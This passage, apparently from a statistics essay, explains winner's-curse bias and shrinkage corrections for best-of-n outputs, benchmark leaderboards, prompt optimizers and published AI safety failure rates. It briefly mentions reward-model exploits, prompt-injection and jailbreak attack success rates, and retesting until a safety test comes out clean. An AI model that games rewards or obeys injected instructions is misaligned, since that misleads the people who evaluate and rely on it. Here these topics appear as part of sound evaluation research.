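To match these remedies, a shrinkage method needs information about how true quality changes with the score, including where quality falls as the score rises. HedgeTune's paired ratings already contain this information, but it uses them only to choose n or λ. A developer could also use them to estimate the quality of every output, then pick the output with the highest estimate. In the mixture example, tuning n gives at most 0.83, while picking by the correct posterior mean gives 1.23 with 100 outputs. That comparison assumes the posterior mean is known exactly, and Khalaf and colleagues did not try using the ratings this way.

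The labels have to include outputs with the highest scores, which random sampling rarely picks. In the mixture, only 0.4% of outputs score above 4.5, so 1,000 randomly chosen ratings would include about four of them. A developer who instead rated the winners of 100 best-of-100 runs would get about 32. As with any posterior mean, these outputs need no further correction for having won. But the estimated curve does need smoothing, because its highest point is also selected for being the highest and, with few ratings, is likely to be too high.

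Matching caution would take more data, because the developer would need to estimate quality from both the score and the prediction error, using ratings of typical and untypical outputs at each score level. Caution doesn't need all these ratings because it assumes that untypical outputs are worse. A few hundred ratings could test that assumption and set the size of the penalty. Regularised best-of-n needs the least data, since comparing true win rates for a few values of M would be enough to choose one.

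These ratings describe one language model and one reward model. If the share of exploits in the example rises from 1% to 2%, the expected quality of an output scoring 3 falls from 1.23 to 1.00. Training the language model towards higher rewards may increase that share, so the developer would need new ratings afterwards.

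## Correcting the benchmark score of the leading model or version

The noise in a benchmark score is easier to measure than the noise in a reward score. A benchmark score is an average over a limited set of tasks, and the task-by-task results show how much it would change with a different set. However, all the models usually attempt the same tasks, so their errors are correlated.

### Error that every candidate shares

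Suppose a test happens to contain unusually easy tasks, which raises every model's score by the same amount. Write each score as

score = true value + shared error + own error.

The difference between the scores of models i and j is then

(true value of i − true value of j) + (own error of i − own error of j).

The shared error cancels when the models are compared, so it can't affect which one scores best. If it also averages zero over possible test sets, the average overstatement in the winner's score comes only from the models' own errors.

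*Selection Bias Correction and Effect Size Estimation Under Dependence* (Tan, Simon and Witten, 2014) gives a rule for normal errors when every pair has the same correlation ρ. The top score is overstated by as much, on average, as if the errors were independent and their variance were multiplied by 1 − ρ. If the models are all equally good, the overstatement is √(1 − ρ) times what it would be if the errors were independent with their original variance. For example, if ten equally good models have scores with a noise standard deviation of 2 points, the top score is on average 3.1 points too high with independent errors and 1.5 points too high with a correlation of 0.75.

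de la Pena, Lin and de la Peña (2026), in *A Selection Premium Decomposition for the Expected Maximum of Random Walks*, reach the same conclusion by following the scores as models answer one question after another. Adding a constant to every model's total leaves the gain from selection unchanged. Each new question adds most to the overstatement when the models are tied, and it adds nothing once the leader is too far ahead for one answer to change the order.

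*Sharp Bounds on the Winner's Bias under Independent and Nonnegatively Correlated Noise* (2026) points out that positive correlation cancels in the score differences that decide the winner but not in the noise of the individual scores. An analyst who calculates an upper limit from each score's noise separately will therefore set it further above the real overstatement when the correlation is positive.

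The shared error is still part of the reported score, though, and no comparison with the other models will show it.

### Resampling fewer tasks than the benchmark has

Xu and colleagues estimate how much the leading model's score is overstated by repeating the ranking on resampled tasks. They start with a table that has one row per task and one column per model.

1. Draw m tasks at random, with replacement, from the N tasks in the benchmark. Keep every model's result on each drawn task, which preserves the correlation between models. The default m is N to the power 0.9, or 268 for a benchmark of 500 tasks.
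2. Average each model's results on the drawn tasks and rank the models again.
3. Take the model that comes first in the new ranking, and subtract its score on the full benchmark from its score on the drawn tasks.
4. Repeat this 5,000 times and average the differences.
5. Multiply the average by √(m/N), because scores from fewer tasks are noisier than the scores to be corrected.
6. Subtract the result from the leader's original score.

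The same steps correct the scores ranked second, third and so on. Tan and colleagues earlier proposed a version of this method that resamples the full number of observations.

The full-size version corrects too little when models are close because, like the bootstrap for published genetic results, it treats the original scores as true values. Suppose the models are all equally good and have independent normal errors with variance σ². The resampled scores then contain this old noise plus new noise with variance σ²N/m, but only the new noise counts towards the difference in step 3. After the rescaling, the bootstrap recovers on average a fraction

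1/√(1 + m/N)

of the true overstatement. That is 71% for a full-size resample, 81% for 268 tasks out of 500 and 98% for 22 out of 500.

Very small resamples have the opposite problem, because they hide real differences between models. Xu and colleagues simulated two models on 500 tasks. When the true gap was half a point, the winner's score was about 1.2 points too high, and the default correction left 0.2 points of that error. When the gap was ten points, the better model nearly always won, so the overstatement was below 0.01 points. The default correction still subtracted 0.18 points, and a correction using resamples of 41 tasks subtracted 0.82.

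Nobody knows the true gaps on a real leaderboard, so choosing m requires judgement. For first place on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults, the correction ranges from 1.12 points with the default to 1.91 with the smallest resample tested. On every benchmark in the study, the default gave the smallest correction of the six settings compared.

### Fourteen leaderboards

The corrections to the first-place scores on the 14 benchmarks range from 0.09 to 3.86 percentage points. The table shows six of them. The last column gives the number of entries in the leading tier, whose likely ranks overlap too much to separate them.

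| Benchmark | Tasks | Entries | Top score | Correction | Leading tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 173 | 79.2 | 0.90 | 13 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 300 | 14 | 72.7 | 1.50 | 9 |
| Tau2 Airline | 50 | 7 | 69.0 | 3.07 | 5 |
| Tau2 Telecom | 114 | 7 | 98.2 | 0.18 | 1 |
| WildBench | 988 | 63 | 79.8 | 0.09 | 2 |
| LiveBench instruction following | 50 | 81 | 86.8 | 3.86 | 19 |

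The largest corrections are on the two benchmarks with 50 tasks. If the leaders are equally good, the overstatement is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of tasks, so halving it takes four times as many tasks. For the models on SWE-bench Verified, Xu and colleagues estimate that reducing the average overstatement to 1 point would take about 630 tasks, and reducing it to half a point would take about 2,500.

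The SWE-bench Verified figures come from a February 2026 snapshot, in which two entries tied for first place. Each entry combines a language model with the software that lets it work on code. The procedure gives a correction of 1.12 points for first place and a smaller one for second, so each tied entry receives the average of the two, 0.90 points. During 2025 the top score on this benchmark rose 13 times, by a median of 0.8 points. Seven of those rises were smaller than 0.90 points, so a new record by a margin that small is weak evidence of a better system.

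The order at the top is also uncertain. Across the resamples, the two leaders came first 30.5% and 29.0% of the time, and the third entry 26.4%. *The Leaderboard Lottery* finds a similar problem in data calibrated to another public ranking, the Open LLM Leaderboard. The reported winner was the best model only 0% to 58% of the time, depending on the task. The paper recommends publishing a set of plausible winners that contains the best model with at least 95% probability.

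To test the correction, Xu and colleagues split each benchmark's tasks in half at random, 200 times. They ranked the models and calculated the correction on one half, then scored the winner on the other. They averaged the error for each benchmark, then averaged the sizes of those errors over the 14 benchmarks. The result fell from 2.38 points without the correction to 0.73 with it. (Half a benchmark gives noisier scores than a whole one, so the uncorrected figure exaggerates the problem on the full leaderboards.)

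The correction reduced the average error on 12 benchmarks and increased it on two, Tau2 Telecom and the pooled LiveBench ranking. Both have a leader well ahead of the rest, and the correction also went too far in the two-model example when the leader was well ahead. On LiveBench instruction following, with only 25 tasks in each half, the error fell from 7.8 points to a still large 3.2.

The correction adjusts only for luck in the choice of benchmark tasks. It doesn't detect models that trained on the tasks or developers who published only their best results.

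### A simulation with known true scores

Xu and colleagues also compared their method with empirical Bayes in a simulation based on SWE-bench Verified. Each simulated task has a difficulty that affects all 173 entries, and each entry has its own ability. They based the simulation's settings on the 472 tasks that some entries solved and others didn't. They then generated 100 artificial benchmarks and, on each, compared the winner's corrected score with its known true value.

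| Correction | Average error (points) | Typical (root-mean-square) error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.41 | 1.97 |
| Bootstrap with fewer tasks | 0.21 | 1.55 |
| Full-size bootstrap | 0.46 | 1.62 |
| Sample splitting | 0.06 | 1.64 |
| Beta-binomial empirical Bayes | 1.10 | 1.75 |

The sample-splitting method ranks the entries on half of the tasks, measures the winner's error on the other half and averages this error over 200 splits. It then multiplies the average by √½ to allow for the smaller test. This removed nearly all of the bias, but the correction varied more in size between benchmarks than the bootstrap's did. The average errors have standard errors of about 0.15 points, so the 1.10 left by empirical Bayes is clearly different from zero, while 0.21 and 0.06 are not.

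The typical errors differ much less than the average errors because all entries are scored on the same randomly drawn tasks, which may be easier or harder than usual. The simulation's settings imply a correlation of roughly 0.45 between the scores of two equally good leading entries. The error they share then has a standard deviation of about 1.3 points, and none of these corrections can remove it because they all use the same tasks.

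### Why the beta-binomial estimate hardly moved the winner

The beta-binomial method, which adds the same imaginary successes and failures to every entry's record, lowered the winner's score by only 0.32 points on average. The method fits those additions to all 173 entries. When scores vary far more across the field than noise can explain, the estimated reliability is close to one and the method barely changes any score. But the winner's luck matters relative to the few entries close to it, and the overall spread provides little information about how close they are.

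An invented example shows how large this error can be. Suppose 173 models have true scores spread evenly from 10% to 76%, with independent noise of 2 points. The true scores have a standard deviation of about 19 points, so the reliability is 0.99. The top score averages about 77.5%, which overstates that model's true score by about 2.7 points, but linear shrinkage lowers it by only 0.4 points. Many models have true scores just below 76% and none above it, so a score of 77.5% almost always owes a good deal to luck. A prior with only two parameters can match the mean and the spread, but it can't represent a field that stops abruptly at 76%. Linear shrinkage had the same problem in Efron's two-block example, where it left an extreme score far above any true value.

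Xu and colleagues also note that their empirical Bayes baseline ignores the dependence between entries that attempt the same tasks. This limitation can't explain why the baseline shrank too little, because treating shared error as each model's own makes the noise look larger and so increases shrinkage. In a wide field the effect is negligible.

When the leading models have similar true scores, counting the error they share as noise can shrink their scores too much. Suppose their true scores have a variance of 1, the errors specific to each model have a variance of 2, and the shared error has a variance of 1.7. The shared error moves all the scores together, so the scores within the group have a variance of about 3, and the correct reliability for comparing the leaders is 1/3. An analyst who subtracts the full noise variance of 3.7 gets a negative number, sets the variance of true scores to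 zero and moves every leader to the group mean. An analyst who had been shrinking the scores too little would therefore shrink them too much after correcting the comparison group but not the noise estimate.

### What a better empirical Bayes estimate would include

The simulation tests a single, rather simple empirical Bayes specification. A better version would estimate the noise from the differences between models' scores on the same tasks. Subtracting one score from another cancels the error they share, so half the variance of the difference is the average variance of the errors specific to each model.

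It would also need a prior flexible enough to describe a distribution with many values crowded near the top. If the analyst in the invented example knew the true distribution, the posterior mean would remove the winner's entire average overstatement of 2.7 points. Estimating that distribution from 173 scores is harder because few of them lie near the top, and the analyst would face the same problems with sparse tails as the gene studies.

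An estimator could also shrink each score towards a prediction based on the entry's language model, software and release date, which would be a more relevant comparison than the average of the whole field. For example, three of the top seven entries on SWE-bench Verified use the same language model, Claude 4.5 Opus, with different software around it.

As with the batters, the analyst has to define the comparison group using something known before seeing the scores. The top five don't meet this requirement, because they reached the top partly by luck. In the simulation, their scores were too high by an average of 0.96 points, so even replacing the winner's score with their average would leave most of the bias.

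Xu and colleagues tested none of these improvements, so their simulation doesn't show how well a good empirical Bayes method would do on a leaderboard. For now, there is better evidence for the bootstrap, which also doesn't need a prior.

### Four versions of one instruction

The comparison group is easier to choose in Hu and Tang's experiments, where a language model rewrites its own instruction. The four versions in each round come from the same starting point, and there is no reason in advance to expect one to be better than another. Many prompt optimizers, programs that search for better instructions, work similarly.

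Each version's measured gain is its score minus that of the current instruction on the same questions. If the current instruction was lucky on those questions, all four gains are too low by the same amount. Hu and Tang model the true gains and the errors as independent and normally distributed. Let μ and s² be the mean and variance of the true gains, c² the variance of the shared error, and e² the variance of each version's own error. For K versions whose measured gains average m, the posterior mean for a version with measured gain z is

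μ + h(z − m) + g(m − μ),

where h = s²/(s² + e²) and g = s²/(s² + e² + Kc²).

The formula multiplies a version's lead over the group's average by h, which doesn't depend on the shared error. It multiplies the difference between the group's average gain and the usual gain of new versions by g, which is smaller than h because averaging several versions does not remove an error they share. If K is 4 and the three variances are equal, h is 1/2 and g is 1/6. Suppose new versions usually lower accuracy by 5 points, but these four appear to raise it by 1 point on average and the best by 4. The best version is then 3 points above the group's average, which is 6 points above the usual gain. The best version's expected true gain is −5 + 3/2 + 6/6, or −2.5 points, so it is better to keep the old instruction.

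As described earlier, using an estimate of h as the discount cut the error in the winners' average lead from 5.0 points to 0.6 with 16 questions. These leads needed a lot of shrinkage because, across nine combinations of task and model, the winner's held-out lead over the other versions was between 1% and 51% of the lead measured on 16 questions.

Linear shrinkage worked well here and badly on the simulated leaderboard, probably because of the comparison group and the noise estimate. The comparison group here had no weak models to make the true differences look large, and Hu and Tang estimated the noise from differences between versions, which removes the error the versions share.

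### A hundred prompts that act like three

Some optimizers score a hundred candidate prompts instead of four. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Pipeline Selection* (2026) measures how different such candidates are, using three text-classification tasks and two small language models. It estimates an effective number of candidates in two ways. One measures how many independent patterns the candidates' right and wrong answers contain, and the other finds how many independent draws would produce the observed gap between the winner and the rest. Both methods suggest that pools of 105 to 111 prompts behave like about 1.5 to 3.5 independent ones.

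The effective number of prompts was only 2% to 4% of the actual number when a language model had generated them, compared with 14% to 24% for handwritten prompts and for paraphrases or mutations of existing prompts. A developer who asks a model for another fifty prompts may therefore get little extra variety.

The overstatement still grew with the number of candidates, reaching 8.8 points for the best of 100 prompts on 100 test questions. The upper bound given earlier for K independent candidates is the noise standard deviation times √(2 log K). A score on 100 questions has a noise standard deviation of at most 5 points, so the bound for 100 candidates can be as high as 15 points. Subtracting a bound of this kind overcorrected enough to be worse than making no correction. Using the effective number of candidates instead of the actual number gave a squared error at least as low as that of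 any other method tested.

Putting the effective number of candidates into the exact formula would correct too little in this case, because the effective number isn't a literal count. With 3.5 candidates the bound is at most about 8 points, close to the measured 8.8, but the expected overstatement for three or four equally good, independent candidates is at most about 5 points. Resampling the stored results avoids the problem because it preserves the correlations between candidates.

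A poor choice also matters less when the candidates are similar. *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific* (2026) examined 12 runs of prompt optimizers on a task of detecting toxic text in several languages. Each run kept between 5 and 17 candidates. The candidate that scored best on the test data seemed to beat the one the optimizer had returned by 2.1 points of accuracy. Adjusting for the advantage of being picked on the test data changed the difference to −0.1 points. The optimizers had lost almost no accuracy because the candidates were practically equivalent.

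### Whether shrinkage improves the whole search

The posterior mean can also be used to decide whether to accept a new version. The simplest rule, greedy acceptance, takes the best of the four candidates whenever its measured gain is positive. This is risky because most rewrites are harmful. The first rewrite of a one-sentence instruction often helped, but in the runs where Hu and Tang checked every candidate, only 4% to 39% of later rewrites were real improvements.

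If errors are independent, the Bayesian rule accepts a version only when its measured gain exceeds −μe²/s², where e² is now the whole noise variance of the gain. For one model and task, the pilot runs gave later rewrites a mean effect μ of −9.4 points, with a standard deviation s of 7.1. If the noise in a gain measured on 16 questions has a standard deviation of 8 points, the threshold is about 12 points, or two more right answers out of 16. With 256 questions, the noise falls to 2 points and the threshold to less than one point.

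The researchers tested this approach in a preregistered study with four combinations of model and task and eight runs of each. The Bayesian rule took its prior from the pilot runs and allowed for shared error. With 16 questions, its final instructions were 2.1 points less accurate on held-out questions than those from greedy acceptance, with a standard error of 1.1. A rule that picked a version on half of the questions and confirmed it on the other half scored 1.6 points lower than greedy acceptance, with a standard error of 1.2. A strict significance test lost 7.4 and 12.3 points on a question-classification task with two models, because it rejected nearly everything.

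These results are compatible with no difference between the Bayesian and greedy rules, and they don't support the idea that better estimates lead to a better search. The formula gives the best single decision on fresh questions when the prior is correct, but the loops used the same questions up to 20 times, and some priors came from very few pilot runs. On a set of grade-school mathematics problems, where the prior came from a single run, the Bayesian rule did 5.7 points worse than the greedy rule.

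Reusing the questions may also make greedy acceptance more cautious. Once a version has won partly by luck on the 16 questions, a challenger has to beat that lucky score on the same questions, which Hu and Tang call lock-in. Consistent with this, later acceptances overstated the true gain by 5.2 points on average, less than the 9.7 their model predicts for fresh questions. However, they did not isolate the cause, and lock-in could also prevent real improvements.

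### Reusing the same test questions

Each later acceptance added less error than expected, but the errors accumulated. With 16 questions, the final version's score exceeded its held-out accuracy by 13 to 20 points in the preregistered runs with greedy acceptance. With 256 questions, the excess was 1 to 5 points.

Hu and Tang found the same problem in GEPA, a prompt optimizer that returns the candidate with the best score on a fixed validation set. With 16 validation questions, GEPA's scores implied a gain of 38.8 points on question classification, but the held-out gain was 19.2. They then restarted GEPA from one of its best programs. On this task and on a set of banking queries, the validation scores implied further gains of 25 points, but the held-out gains were 1.6 and 4.1 points.

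Shrinkage based on differences between versions can't remove the error they share, because that error cancels when the versions are compared. The accepted instruction was selected for doing well on these questions, and later rewrites may inherit some of that advantage. If they do, the shared error no longer averages zero. It can be measured only by testing the versions on new questions.

The table compares three ways to estimate the total gain from a run by their typical (root-mean-square) error in points. The fresh questions were not used for selection, and only the first and latest instructions needed to be tested on them.

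| Estimate of the gain | 16 reused questions | 64 reused questions | 256 reused questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores on the reused questions | 15.5 | 9.0 | 4.7 |
| The same scores after shrinkage | 10.7 | 7.6 | 5.3 |
| Scores on 64 fresh questions | 5.7 | 6.3 | 6.7 |

For the runs with 16 questions, testing on 64 fresh questions reduced the error far more than shrinkage did. It took 128 extra evaluations, about a tenth as many as the search had used. With 256 reused questions, the original scores were slightly more accurate than the shrunken ones and also more accurate than the scores on fresh questions, because there was less overfitting to correct and 64 fresh questions give a noisy estimate. Even an error of 5.7 points is about as large as a typical gain in the runs with 16 questions, so confirming an improvement of a few points would take several hundred fresh questions.

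*Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026; a different group from the leaderboard study) proposes a reporting procedure for such searches. Once the search ends, the developer freezes a shortlist of candidates, then repeatedly splits the held-out data, choosing a candidate from the shortlist on one part and scoring it on the other. The resulting figure describes the whole process of tuning and choosing, rather than one version that scored well by luck.

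Developers can reuse a public leaderboard's tasks in the same way when they submit a system, look at its score and submit a revised one. The leaderboard bootstrap treats the entries as fixed, so it doesn't correct for revisions that fit those particular tasks. A benchmark's operator could estimate that part of the error by scoring the leading entries on new tasks of the same kind.

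## Discounting the reported safety of the models that test safest

In a safety test, a tester usually sends a model n harmful requests, and a grader counts the x answers that give harmful help. The model with the lowest failure rate, x/n, probably has a higher true rate than the test measured. For recent models the lowest measured rate is often zero, which is unlikely to hold over millions of conversations.

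### How selection enters a safety result

Developers publish many of these results in a system card, a document that accompanies a new model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, describes one language model released in two forms with different safeguards. In many of its safety tables, Anthropic prints the best score in each column in bold and notes that the bolding ignores the margin of error. Readers who go by the bold figures are therefore selecting the best scores without allowing for that error.

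Developers save snapshots of a model during training, and they may already have chosen among them by safety score before anyone reads the table. A developer who releases the snapshot with the best safety score also releases one whose score is partly luck. Outside testers may see a different snapshot from the one released. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, based its summary of Claude Mythos 5.2 on an early snapshot and on observations from about seven weeks before publication. Anthropic could review and edit the summary, and METR approved the final text.

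Developers also fix problems and test again. In long conversations about self-harm, Fable 5.1 responded appropriately 60% of the time by itself and 94% of the time with the system prompt, the standing instructions used in Anthropic's chat product. Before the launch, Anthropic added wording to that prompt to correct weaknesses its reviewers had found. It had made similar changes for the previous models in June. These fixes may well be real improvements, but a retest on the same conversations can't show whether they help in other conversations.

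A developer who keeps fixing and retesting a model will eventually get a clean result, even if the fixes do nothing. A model with a true failure rate of 1% has a 13% chance of getting through 200 independent prompts without a failure. If the developer tests it five times, using 200 new prompts each time, the chance of at least one clean result is 51%, and with ten tests it is 76%. The chances are the same for five or ten snapshots with that failure rate, each tested once on its own prompts.

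Developers never publish some of their results, and there may be many of these. For its assessment of Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) received scores on 212 benchmarks from Anthropic, while the system card covers a few dozen capability benchmarks. Those scores measure capability, not safety, and nothing suggests that Anthropic left out the bad ones.

### Small tests and results of zero

Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (*Position*, 2026; first circulated in 2025) found that commonly used safety datasets typically contain only 100 to 500 harmful prompts. Researchers often use just part of a dataset, sometimes as few as 40 prompts. If an attack succeeds on 75 of 150 prompts, the 95% interval for its true success rate runs from 42% to 58%. Researchers rarely report such intervals, and Beyer and colleagues argue that they should.

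Several of Anthropic's tests are no larger. The table gives the range of failure rates over the models in each comparison.

| Test | Size | Failure rates |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful election requests | 300 prompts | 0% to 0.33% |
| Malicious use of a coding agent | 61 prompts, 10 runs each | 9.3% to 16.4% |
| Malicious computer use | 112 tasks | 6.3% to 15.3% |

The 610 runs of the coding test provide less information than runs of 610 separate prompts would, because they use only 61 prompts. A failure rate near 10% would have a standard error of 1.2 percentage points if all the runs were independent, but 3.8 points if every run of the same prompt had the same outcome.

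On the election test, four of the five entries had a harmless rate of 100%, and Anthropic printed no margin of error for them. Mythos 5.1 gave one harmful answer, for a rate of 99.67% with a margin of 0.66 points. The usual formula for the standard error, √(p(1 − p)/n), gives zero when there are no failures, so the perfect scores appear to have no uncertainty.

A better upper bound comes from asking which true rates make a clean result unlikely. A model with failure rate p passes n independent prompts with probability (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% gives a 95% upper bound of

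1 − 0.05^(1/n),

which is close to 3/n. For 300 prompts it is about 1%.

Models also vary from one run to the next. In *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior*, Kher, Wu and colleagues (2026) track this uncertainty for each prompt. They start with a beta prior for the chance that the model behaves in a certain way, such as refusing, and update it after each response. They can then estimate how many prompts have a refusal rate above some level, and next sample the prompt expected to reduce the uncertainty most. On two benchmarks for AI agents, choosing prompts this way took 43% to 44% fewer responses than sampling every prompt equally. It helped little on 100 harmful prompts from JailbreakBench, because the model, GPT-4o-mini, behaved the same way on nearly all of them.

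This method gives each prompt its own independent prior, which can make the estimated failure rate too high when failures are rare. Suppose each prior is uniform, and a model is run ten times on each of 100 prompts and refuses every time. The estimated failure rate for every prompt is then 1/12, so the average is 8.3% even though none of the 1,000 responses was a failure. A prior estimated from all the prompts together would give a much lower average.

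### A model that fails 0 of 200 tests

Suppose a model fails none of 200 independent tests. If someone chose the model before testing, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 1.5%. If it was chosen for having the best result of ten models, that bound is too low, because ten models that each fail 1.5% of the time have a 40% chance of producing at least one clean result. The simplest correction divides the allowed error probability by ten, from 0.05 to 0.005, which raises the bound to 2.6%.

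Suppose that comparable models fail 3% of the time on average. A beta prior adds *a* imaginary failures and *b* imaginary successes to the record, so the model with no failures in 200 tests has a posterior mean failure rate of *a*/(*a* + *b* + 200). The group's average fixes the ratio of *a* to *b*, but the posterior mean also depends on their sum.

| a + b | What the prior asserts about true failure rates | Chance that a model has a clean result | Posterior mean after 0 of 200 | 95% posterior upper limit |
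|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Half are below 0.8%, and 9% are above 10% | 39% | 0.14% | 0.7% |
| 100 | 95% are between 0.6% and 7% | 4% | 1.0% | 2.1% |
| 1,000 | 95% are between 2% and 4% | 0.4% | 2.5% | 3.3% |

When a + b is 10, models differ widely in safety and many are nearly perfect, so a clean result is good evidence that this model is one of them. When a + b is 1,000, all models are about equally safe, so a clean result is mostly luck and 200 tests barely change the estimate. The posterior mean is then 2.5%, which is above the 1.5% upper bound because the bound doesn't use any information about other models.

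We can choose between these priors using results from other models, but not using the 200 tests on this model alone, because each prior predicts how often a model will pass all 200 tests. If four models in ten had passed them all, that would favour a + b = 10, and if one in 250 had, that would favour a + b = 1,000.

An analyst can also use the other models' failure counts. If ten models have 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 9, 12 and 18 failures in 200 tests each, the average failure rate is 3% and the variance of the rates is 0.00078, of which noise accounts for about 0.00015. Treating the rest as true differences between the models, the method of moments gives a + b ≈ 45. The estimated failure rate for the model with no failures is then 0.55%.

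Ten models are too few for a precise answer. Leaving out the model with 18 failures lowers the group's average but raises a + b to 86, so the estimate for the clean model rises to 0.70%. Weak models had the same effect on the simulated leaderboard.

### What the published rates imply

Anthropic's own tables show how much the answer depends on the test. In the calculations below, we take the printed margins to be 95% intervals and treat the entries as independent. The entries aren't actually independent, because all the models were given the same test and two of the entries, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, are forms of one model. As on the leaderboards, ignoring shared error tends to shrink the scores too much.

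The main test of single harmful requests covers 16 policy areas in seven languages. Without a system prompt, Mythos 5 has the lowest failure rate, at 2.91% with a margin of 0.20 points. The five failure rates vary by far more than their margins, so the reliability for Mythos 5 is about 0.99 and shrinkage raises its rate only to 2.92%.

The long conversations about self-harm are at the other extreme. Claude Opus 5 has the best result, with inappropriate behaviour in 31% of conversations, and the other four entries range from 37% to 46%. The margins of error are between 9 and 14 points. The five rates vary less than noise of this size alone would produce, so the estimated variance of true rates is zero and Opus 5's rate moves all the way to the group average of 39%.

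The computer-use test falls in between. Opus 5 failed on 6.25% of the tasks and the three other models on about 14% to 15%. With four scores, the method of moments gives a reliability of 0.45 and an estimate of 9.7% for Opus 5. The James–Stein formula gives 0.82 and 7.4%, and we can't tell from the data which is better.

### Choosing models to compare

Older models may not be a fair comparison for a new one. In the test of single harmful requests, Fable 5.1 failed 5.33% of the time, with a margin of 0.73 points, while the four earlier entries failed between 2.91% and 3.66% of the time. A prior fitted only to those four has a mean of 3.24% and very little spread. Using it would shrink Fable 5.1's estimated rate to about 4.1%, which amounts to treating more than half of its excess failures as noise. Including Fable 5.1 when fitting the prior makes the prior much wider and raises the estimate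 to 5.1%.

Anthropic's reviewers traced most of the gap between Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 to answers about illegal drugs, in which the model often refused the request and then gave related practical details. Because this pattern was consistent, shrinking the gap away would have been a mistake. A new training method can make a model differ from its predecessors by more than they ever differed from one another, so the prior for a new model should be wider than the spread among old ones.

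An analyst could also shrink each rate towards a prediction based on the model's size, release date and developer. Assuming that newer models are safer would have misled the analyst here, and size is often secret. The developer probably matters more. On a benchmark of hidden instructions that try to hijack an AI agent, an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 1.0% of the time against Fable 5.1, 4.8% against Opus 5 and 6.5% against Fable 5. The lowest rate for any other developer's model was 9.2%, and most were between 24% and 53%. Shrinking the result of a small test of a new Claude model towards the average of all developers would probably make the model look much too vulnerable.

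But each extra fact in the regression leaves less data for estimating how much true rates vary around the prediction. With five entries, a regression on three facts and a constant leaves one degree of freedom for that estimate.

The comparison group should contain only models that took the same version of the test, so someone has to rerun the older models after each revision. In 2025 Anthropic reported failure rates of 2.73% for Claude Opus 4 and 1.24% for Opus 4.1 on an earlier version of the single-request test. These can't be added to the 2026 figures because Anthropic has since revised the test. In its 2026 card, Anthropic warns that results for earlier models differ from those in previous cards for this reason.

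Results from different laboratories are even harder to combine. Beyer and colleagues ran one automated attack on one small Llama model and varied only details such as prompt formatting and numerical precision. The attack's success rate ranged from 71% to 85%, and removing the system prompt lowered it to 47%. In a pooled analysis, such differences would look like differences between models.

The attacks in the benchmark of hidden instructions come from public competitions against particular models, which tend to do worse on the benchmark because people tailored the attacks to them. Anthropic therefore left those models out of its comparison. The testers ran the Claude models without special protection against hidden instructions, but Anthropic believes they tested other developers' models as publicly available, with whatever safeguards those include.

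### When only the good results appear

If developers publish only favourable results, the prior describes only models that tested well. Of the ten imaginary models, six had five failures or fewer. The table compares an analyst who sees all ten results with one who would see only those six if the others went unpublished.

| | All ten results | Six published results |
|---|---|---|
| Group average | 3.0% | 1.25% |
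| Estimated a + b | 45 | 475 |
| Estimate for the model with 0 failures | 0.55% | 0.88% |
| Estimate for the model with 5 failures | 2.6% | 1.6% |

The missing results make the models look safer as a group and more alike. The lower average failure rate lowers the estimates, but the narrower spread means stronger shrinkage toward that average. For the model with no failures, the stronger shrinkage raises the estimate by more than the lower average reduces it, so the estimate is too high. The estimate for the model with five failures is too low, and an untested model would get a forecast of 1.25% instead of 3%. The estimates for the six published models average 1.25%, compared with 1.57% when the analyst has all the data.

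With the right prior, a published model's estimate would need no further correction for publication, for the reason behind Dawid's paradox. But that prior is hard to estimate from the published results alone. An analyst who knows the publication rule can partly solve this problem, as with genetic effects that pass a threshold. For each candidate prior, the analyst divides the probability of each published failure count by the probability that a model would have five failures or fewer. The prior that makes the published results most probable after this division describes all the models, including the unpublished ones. But six low counts contain little information about how bad the unpublished results were, and developers don't publish such a rule. Knowing how many models were tested would help more.

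### Why report an upper limit as well

The posterior mean is the right estimate to use in a decision if each failure does the same amount of harm. A company that expects a million harmful requests and has a posterior mean failure rate of 1% should expect 10,000 harmful answers, and it can weigh their harm against the model's benefits.

The consequences of failures often aren't proportional to their number. A regulator may ban models that fail more than 2% of the time, or one severe failure may matter more than a thousand mild ones. Suppose one model fails 0 of 200 tests, another fails 20 of 2,000, and the prior has a mean of 3% and a + b = 100.

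| | 0 of 200 | 20 of 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Posterior mean | 1.0% | 1.1% |
| 95% upper limit | 2.1% | 1.5% |
| Chance that the true rate is above 2% | 6% | Less than 0.1% |

The model with no failures has a slightly lower expected failure rate, but the model with 20 failures is the safer choice for anyone who needs a failure rate below 2%.

The upper limit on the failure rate also depends on the prior. For a model with no failures in 200 tests, the limit is 0.7% with a + b = 10 and 1.5% from the tests alone. A developer who relies on the 0.7% limit is assuming that many models really are nearly perfect. When failures would be very harmful, it is safer to report both limits and to adjust the one without the prior for the number of candidates.

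Another way to allow for the greater harm of overstating safety is to grade conservatively, as Anthropic does in its test of harmful requests. Many of the answers its grader flagged actively discouraged drug use but included procedural detail. Conservative grading helps reviewers find problems, but the failure rate no longer estimates how often the model does serious harm. If graders instead score answers as accurately as they can and the caution goes into the upper limit, readers can see how large the allowance is.

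### Errors that shrinkage leaves in place

Grader mistakes are one source of systematic error, which shrinkage can't remove. If a grader misses half of all harmful answers, the upper bound on the rate of harmful answers after it finds none in 200 is 3% instead of 1.5%. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs*, had two language models grade the same 5,040 responses. One grader judged whether the response helped with a harmful task, and the other whether it contained unsafe material. Their agreement, on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect, ranged from −0.24 to 0.42 depending on the model that wrote the responses. A developer can measure grader errors by having people check a sample of answers, including ones the grader passed.

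Test prompts may also differ from the prompts a model receives in use. Beyer and colleagues describe the common datasets as repetitive, mostly short and only in English. The results of attack tests also depend on the attacker. The testing company Gray Swan attacked Fable 5.1 in 40 coding scenarios, with 200 attempts at each. Its older automated attacker succeeded in 9.26% of attempts and a stronger version in 56.87%. Shrinking the 9.26% towards other models' results against the older attacker would not have predicted the 56.87%.

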